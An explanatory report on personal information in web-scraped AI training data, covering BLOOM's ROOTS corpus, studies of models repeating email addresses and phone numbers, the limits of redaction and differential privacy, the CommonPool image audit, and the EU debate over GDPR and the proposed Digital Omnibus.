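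BLOOM may not be able to repeat Marta's post in any case. Piktus and colleagues found that it correctly continued Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, which has at least 47 sources in ROOTS, but failed to continue a less famous passage from *Macbeth*, which has at least seven. Two quotations are weak evidence, but the result fits the link between repetition and memorization, so someone whose details appear on dozens of pages has more reason to worry than Marta does.

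The search tool came out after BLOOM, so people could not use it to find their details before BigScience trained the model on them, and by then removal from the model was almost impossible. To remove Marta's post, BigScience would have had to retrain BLOOM without it or find a reliable way to erase its effect on the trained model. Neither would have changed the copies people had already downloaded.

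## The dispute over personal data in web-scraped training text, 2023 to 2026

BigScience could not tell how much harm the personal information left in ROOTS might do once a model had trained on it. Researchers have since measured how often other models repeat such information and debated whether redaction can protect people at all. European regulators and governments have considered whether developers may use scraped personal data without consent, which BigScience found impossible to obtain.

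### How often models repeat identifiers

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), Subramani, Ghate and Diab tested Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the Pile. They collected 483 real email addresses, IP addresses and North American phone numbers by searching the Pile with regular expressions and checking a sample of the matches by hand.

For each one, they gave the model up to 80 tokens of the text that came just before it in the original document (a token is a word or part of a word). The model then continued the text, always choosing the most likely next token. For Marta Quill's forum post, the prompt would end at "otherwise ring", and they would check whether the model wrote her number.

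The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the identifiers exactly. The smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%.

| Type | 160 million parameters | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 2.3% | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| IP address | 4.7% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| Phone number | 1.6% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Phone number with +1 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 4.9% |

The phone percentages work out to only 2 of 61 numbers without the country code and 4 of 81 with it, too few to show much about the effect of model size. For email and IP addresses, size has a clear effect up to 2.8 billion parameters but not beyond.

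The evidence on training length is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, memorization increases with more training, but in the detailed results the average similarity between the model's output and the real identifier hardly changed between the halfway point and the end. Stopping training early would therefore have done little to protect people.

Prompts of only ten tokens still gave an average similarity of 0.34, where 1 is an exact copy. This result is harder to interpret because partial matches raise the score. A model that wrote only "@example.com" would score about 0.5 on Marta's email address. Even an exact match may be a good guess, since many email addresses contain the owner's name, which often appears just before the address.

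The test also assumes that someone already has the text leading up to the identifier. If the page is still online, they could read the rest of it there. The risk is greater when the page is gone or somebody has removed the identifier from it.

Subramani and colleagues did not test BLOOM, although they mention that BigScience used a preliminary version of their filters on ROOTS. BLOOM is about 25 times as large as their largest model, which suggests it memorized more, but their results level off, so extrapolating from them is risky. Redaction and deduplication should also have reduced the number of identifiers BLOOM could learn from OSCAR.

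ROOTS would be unusually well suited to such a test because BigScience kept the identifiers that it redacted before training. If BLOOM still completed some of them, it must have guessed them or learned them from another copy. A researcher could estimate how much the redaction helped by comparing how often BLOOM completes these identifiers with how often it completes identifiers from web pages that BigScience never redacted.

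Identifiers are also the easiest kind of personal information to test for. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on models trained on clinical notes. More than 4% of the generated sentences that named a patient also named one of that patient's true medical conditions. Some of those matches could be chance, because many patients share common conditions. BigScience's patterns would not match anything in such a sentence.

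### The argument that redaction cannot preserve privacy

Brown and colleagues go further and argue that no amount of redaction can make a language model private. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information respects privacy when it fits the expectations of the setting. Those expectations depend on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the sender shares it. A change in any of these can turn acceptable sharing into a privacy violation.

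Marta told other forum members about her multiple sclerosis because she wanted advice about work. If a model repeats this to an employer, the same information reaches a different recipient on different terms, and replacing her phone number with KEY doesn't prevent that.

A program would also have trouble finding everything that gives a secret away. In one of the paper's examples, Alice tells Bob about her divorce, Bob asks about custody of her children, and Bob later tells Charlie. Deleting Alice's messages would leave the secret in Bob's messages. His question to Alice never mentions divorce, so to catch it, a program would have to understand why people ask about custody.

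Deduplication has a similar limit because it searches for copied passages. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for a year before publication. Their messages would have repeated the same secrets in different words, so deduplication would have missed most of the repetition.

The main technical alternative is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training procedure *A* has this property, for a chosen value ε, if for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible models,

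Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

When ε is small, training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without the record, so the model can't reveal much about it. But it is hard to decide what counts as a record. Suppose each forum post is one record and ε is 0.5. Including Marta's post can then make any outcome at most about 1.6 times as likely. But if four people reply and mention her illness, the secret is in five records, and applying the inequality five times raises the limit to about 12. Brown and colleagues point out that there is no clear upper limit on how many people may share a secret.

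Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train only on text that its writers explicitly intended for the public. This would have been difficult for BigScience, which was short of text even after its participants had chosen hundreds of sources. It also would not protect everyone because, as Brown and colleagues note, some people publish someone else's details to harm that person.

The case for partial redaction is more modest. Brown and colleagues accept that it can reduce the risk "to some (unknown) extent" and works for information with a fixed format. The Pythia results support this case, because email addresses were the type of personal information that the models repeated most often and are among the easiest to detect. Subramani and colleagues recommend aggressive filtering for this reason. Removing email addresses prevents a fairly common leak, even though a leak of someone's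 illness may do more damage.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that removing some personal information can lead a model to memorize what remains. If that effect is large, a project that redacts only the easy cases may increase the risk for people whose information it missed.

### The CommonPool audit

Hong and colleagues' own study examined DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images that its creators gathered from Common Crawl. Like ROOTS, which is a text corpus, it is far too large for people to check by hand. Its creators relied on a face detector, and the download program blurs the faces the detector found.

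In April 2025 the auditors downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection. They used software to read any text in the images, ran Presidio and keyword searches over that text and the captions, and then inspected possible cases themselves. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences, US social security numbers and birth certificates, including some that belonged to children.

The auditors searched by keyword for résumés and cover letters and could still download 3,634 of the images they found. Of these, 805 were legible and not obviously fake. The auditors then looked for the people online and counted a document only if at least three details, such as a job title, a city or a graduation year, matched a public profile or news report, which left 168. Scaled up to the full collection, this gives between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. Some of the documents gave the person's disability,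 religion or criminal record, or the birth dates of their children.

To test the blurring, the auditors ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original detector had found none, and 854 of these showed real people. From this they estimated that the blurring missed faces in 100 to 119 million images across the whole collection. Most of the faces are small and would be hard to recognise. Both detectors will have missed some faces, so the true number is probably higher.

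Better face detection would have solved only part of the problem. CommonPool's creators did not remove names or identifiers from the captions, so a caption could name a person whose face was blurred. Some image files also included the owner's name and the exact place where the photo was taken. As with ROOTS, a reader could often identify the person from the remaining information.

The audit shows that a small random sample and several rounds of manual checking are enough to find serious failures in a very large dataset. It can't show how well BigScience's patterns worked, because no such patterns were used on CommonPool's text.

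### Redaction and opt-outs in later corpora

Later open corpora have mostly used regular expressions to find a short list of identifiers. *Dolma* (2024) describes a three-trillion-token English corpus filtered for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. The filter replaced matches with labels in documents that had up to five, and removed documents that had six or more, on the reasoning that a page full of contact details probably contains other personal information.

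Dolma's developers applied these patterns to text from Common Crawl, C4, Reddit and GitHub, including code and forum discussions that BigScience would have left alone. The phone pattern may have achieved little. Subramani and colleagues tested the detectors that they say Dolma's developers used, and almost none of the phone numbers those detectors flagged in the Pile were real.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Its creators anonymised email addresses and public IP addresses for the release. They covered fewer types of personal information than BigScience did, but they covered them across the whole corpus. FineWeb-2 extends the approach to more than 1,000 languages. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model that used some of this text, warns that names and phone numbers may still be present and mentions a form for people who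 want their information removed.

The form is meant for removal requests, unlike the flags in the ROOTS Search Tool, but people have to suspect that the corpus contains information about them before they fill it in.

A website's operators can object on behalf of everyone who writes there by using robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Common Crawl respects it, but Hong and colleagues note that many sites have added restrictions on AI crawlers only since 2023. CommonPool used snapshots from 2014 to 2022, and those in ROOTS are also too old to reflect the change. Pages from a forum whose operators object today can still end up in a corpus built from old snapshots, unless the people building it check the forum's current robots.txt and remove them.

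When several organisations are involved, it can also happen that none of them takes responsibility. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier image dataset that, like CommonPool, consists of links. One of its creators replied that the website hosting them was responsible, because the dataset's curators "are not hosting any of these images". BigScience's framework would have ruled out this answer by giving every dataset a host with a duty to act.

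### European law on scraped personal data

The GDPR protects personal data even when anyone can read it online. A developer who scrapes it needs a lawful ground under Article 6, and without consent the most likely one is legitimate interest. That ground allows an organisation to use personal data for a genuine purpose of its own unless the affected people's interests and rights outweigh it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed AI models in Opinion 28/2024 at the Irish regulator's request. It did not rule out legitimate interest as a legal basis for processing personal data, and left the decision to a case-by-case assessment. Velli (2024), in *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, explains that people's reasonable expectations count in that assessment. If the balance seems to go against the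 developer, the developer may be able to correct it with protective measures beyond those the law already requires.

IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* lists some of the measures the EDPB gives as examples, including masking personal data, publishing information about the model, offering an unconditional right to opt out, and using "unlearning" techniques to deal with memorized data. BigScience had taken some of these measures before the EDPB issued its opinion, but the opt-out would probably have been its weakest point.

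The EDPB also considered models that developers had trained on unlawfully processed data. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* explains that such training can affect whether later use of the model is lawful, unless the model is properly anonymous. The parroting results are relevant because it is hard to call a model anonymous if it completes a private person's email address. The opinion left the details of web scraping for separate guidelines, which the EDPB still listed as work in progress in April 2025.

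Marta's post would raise a further difficulty because it mentions her health. Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits the use of health data and other sensitive categories, with a few exceptions, including one for information that the person has "manifestly made public". Marta posted it herself, but Hong and colleagues argue that people who publish something for one audience have not necessarily published it for every use. If her neighbour had written the post, the exception would not apply.

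American state laws restrict scrapers less. California's privacy law excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person made public. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this could exempt large parts of a web-scraped dataset, but argue that automatic crawling gives no reasonable basis for that belief, because a crawler can't tell what the writer intended.

### The proposed change to the GDPR

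In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* summarises two changes that would affect training data. One would narrow the definition of personal data, so that data whose direct identifiers have been replaced would no longer count as personal for an organisation without the means to re-identify anyone. The other would state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI systems, subject to conditions.

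The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. It rejected the new definition but kept the provision on AI training, now called Article 88bis (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

Supporters and critics disagree about how much this provision would change. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that developers often rely on legitimate interest already, and that the new article would settle a legal dispute over whether they may. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) says that the legal basis would still be Article 6 and that people would keep their right to object.

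The privacy campaign group noyb, by contrast, argues in *AI* (2026) that the law would simply assume that a company's interest outweighs the individual's whenever AI is involved. The Council added references to the right to object and to companies' duty to provide proper safeguards, but noyb notes that both already apply. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls the result a "digital expropriation of Europeans".

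These readings differ on the important question of whether a developer would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people in the data. If so, the EDPB's list of protective measures would still matter a good deal, because developers would need those measures to pass the balancing test. Without that requirement, people would depend mainly on the right to object, which is of little use if they don't know a company has their data.

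None of this was law by December 2026. The European Parliament expected to agree on its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council could not begin until it had done so. Ströbele Romero (2026) wrote in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart. In its *Ranking* (2026), noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and the EU's related privacy rules.

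### Openness and privacy

Using people's data can be lawful and still be unfair to them. In *The Great Scrape* (2025), the legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that scraping conflicts with the basic assumptions of many privacy laws, though they accept that it makes web search, archives and valuable research possible. As Hong and colleagues summarise the argument, people usually get no notice that someone has taken their data, have no chance to consent or opt out, and often can't ask for deletion because they don't know who has it.

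The last of these objections is weaker against a corpus that people can search, such as ROOTS, than against a company's secret training data. Research also depends on access. Subramani and colleagues chose Pythia partly because its training data was open, and Hong and colleagues could audit CommonPool only because they could download it. Interest in searchable corpora has continued. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), a paper on full-text search of training data, cites the ROOTS tool.

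But publishing a dataset also creates more copies of it. Users had downloaded the DataComp datasets, including CommonPool, 2.2 million times by the time of the audit. CommonPool's creators intended it for academic research, but its licence allows commercial use. Anyone who downloads it can also switch off the face blurring. A dataset's creators may correct their own version after an audit, as LAION did after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, but this doesn't change the copies other people already have.

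Criticism may also fall mainly on the projects that allow inspection. Hong and colleagues worry that their audit could lead developers to disclose less to avoid legal risk, though they note that many already disclose little about their training data. A company that keeps its corpus secret avoids this kind of audit, but its models may still repeat text from that corpus.

Opening training data to inspection helps people most when someone has both the duty and the means to act on the problems inspectors find. A project can also let outsiders search its data for problems without giving everyone a copy, as BigScience did with ROOTS.
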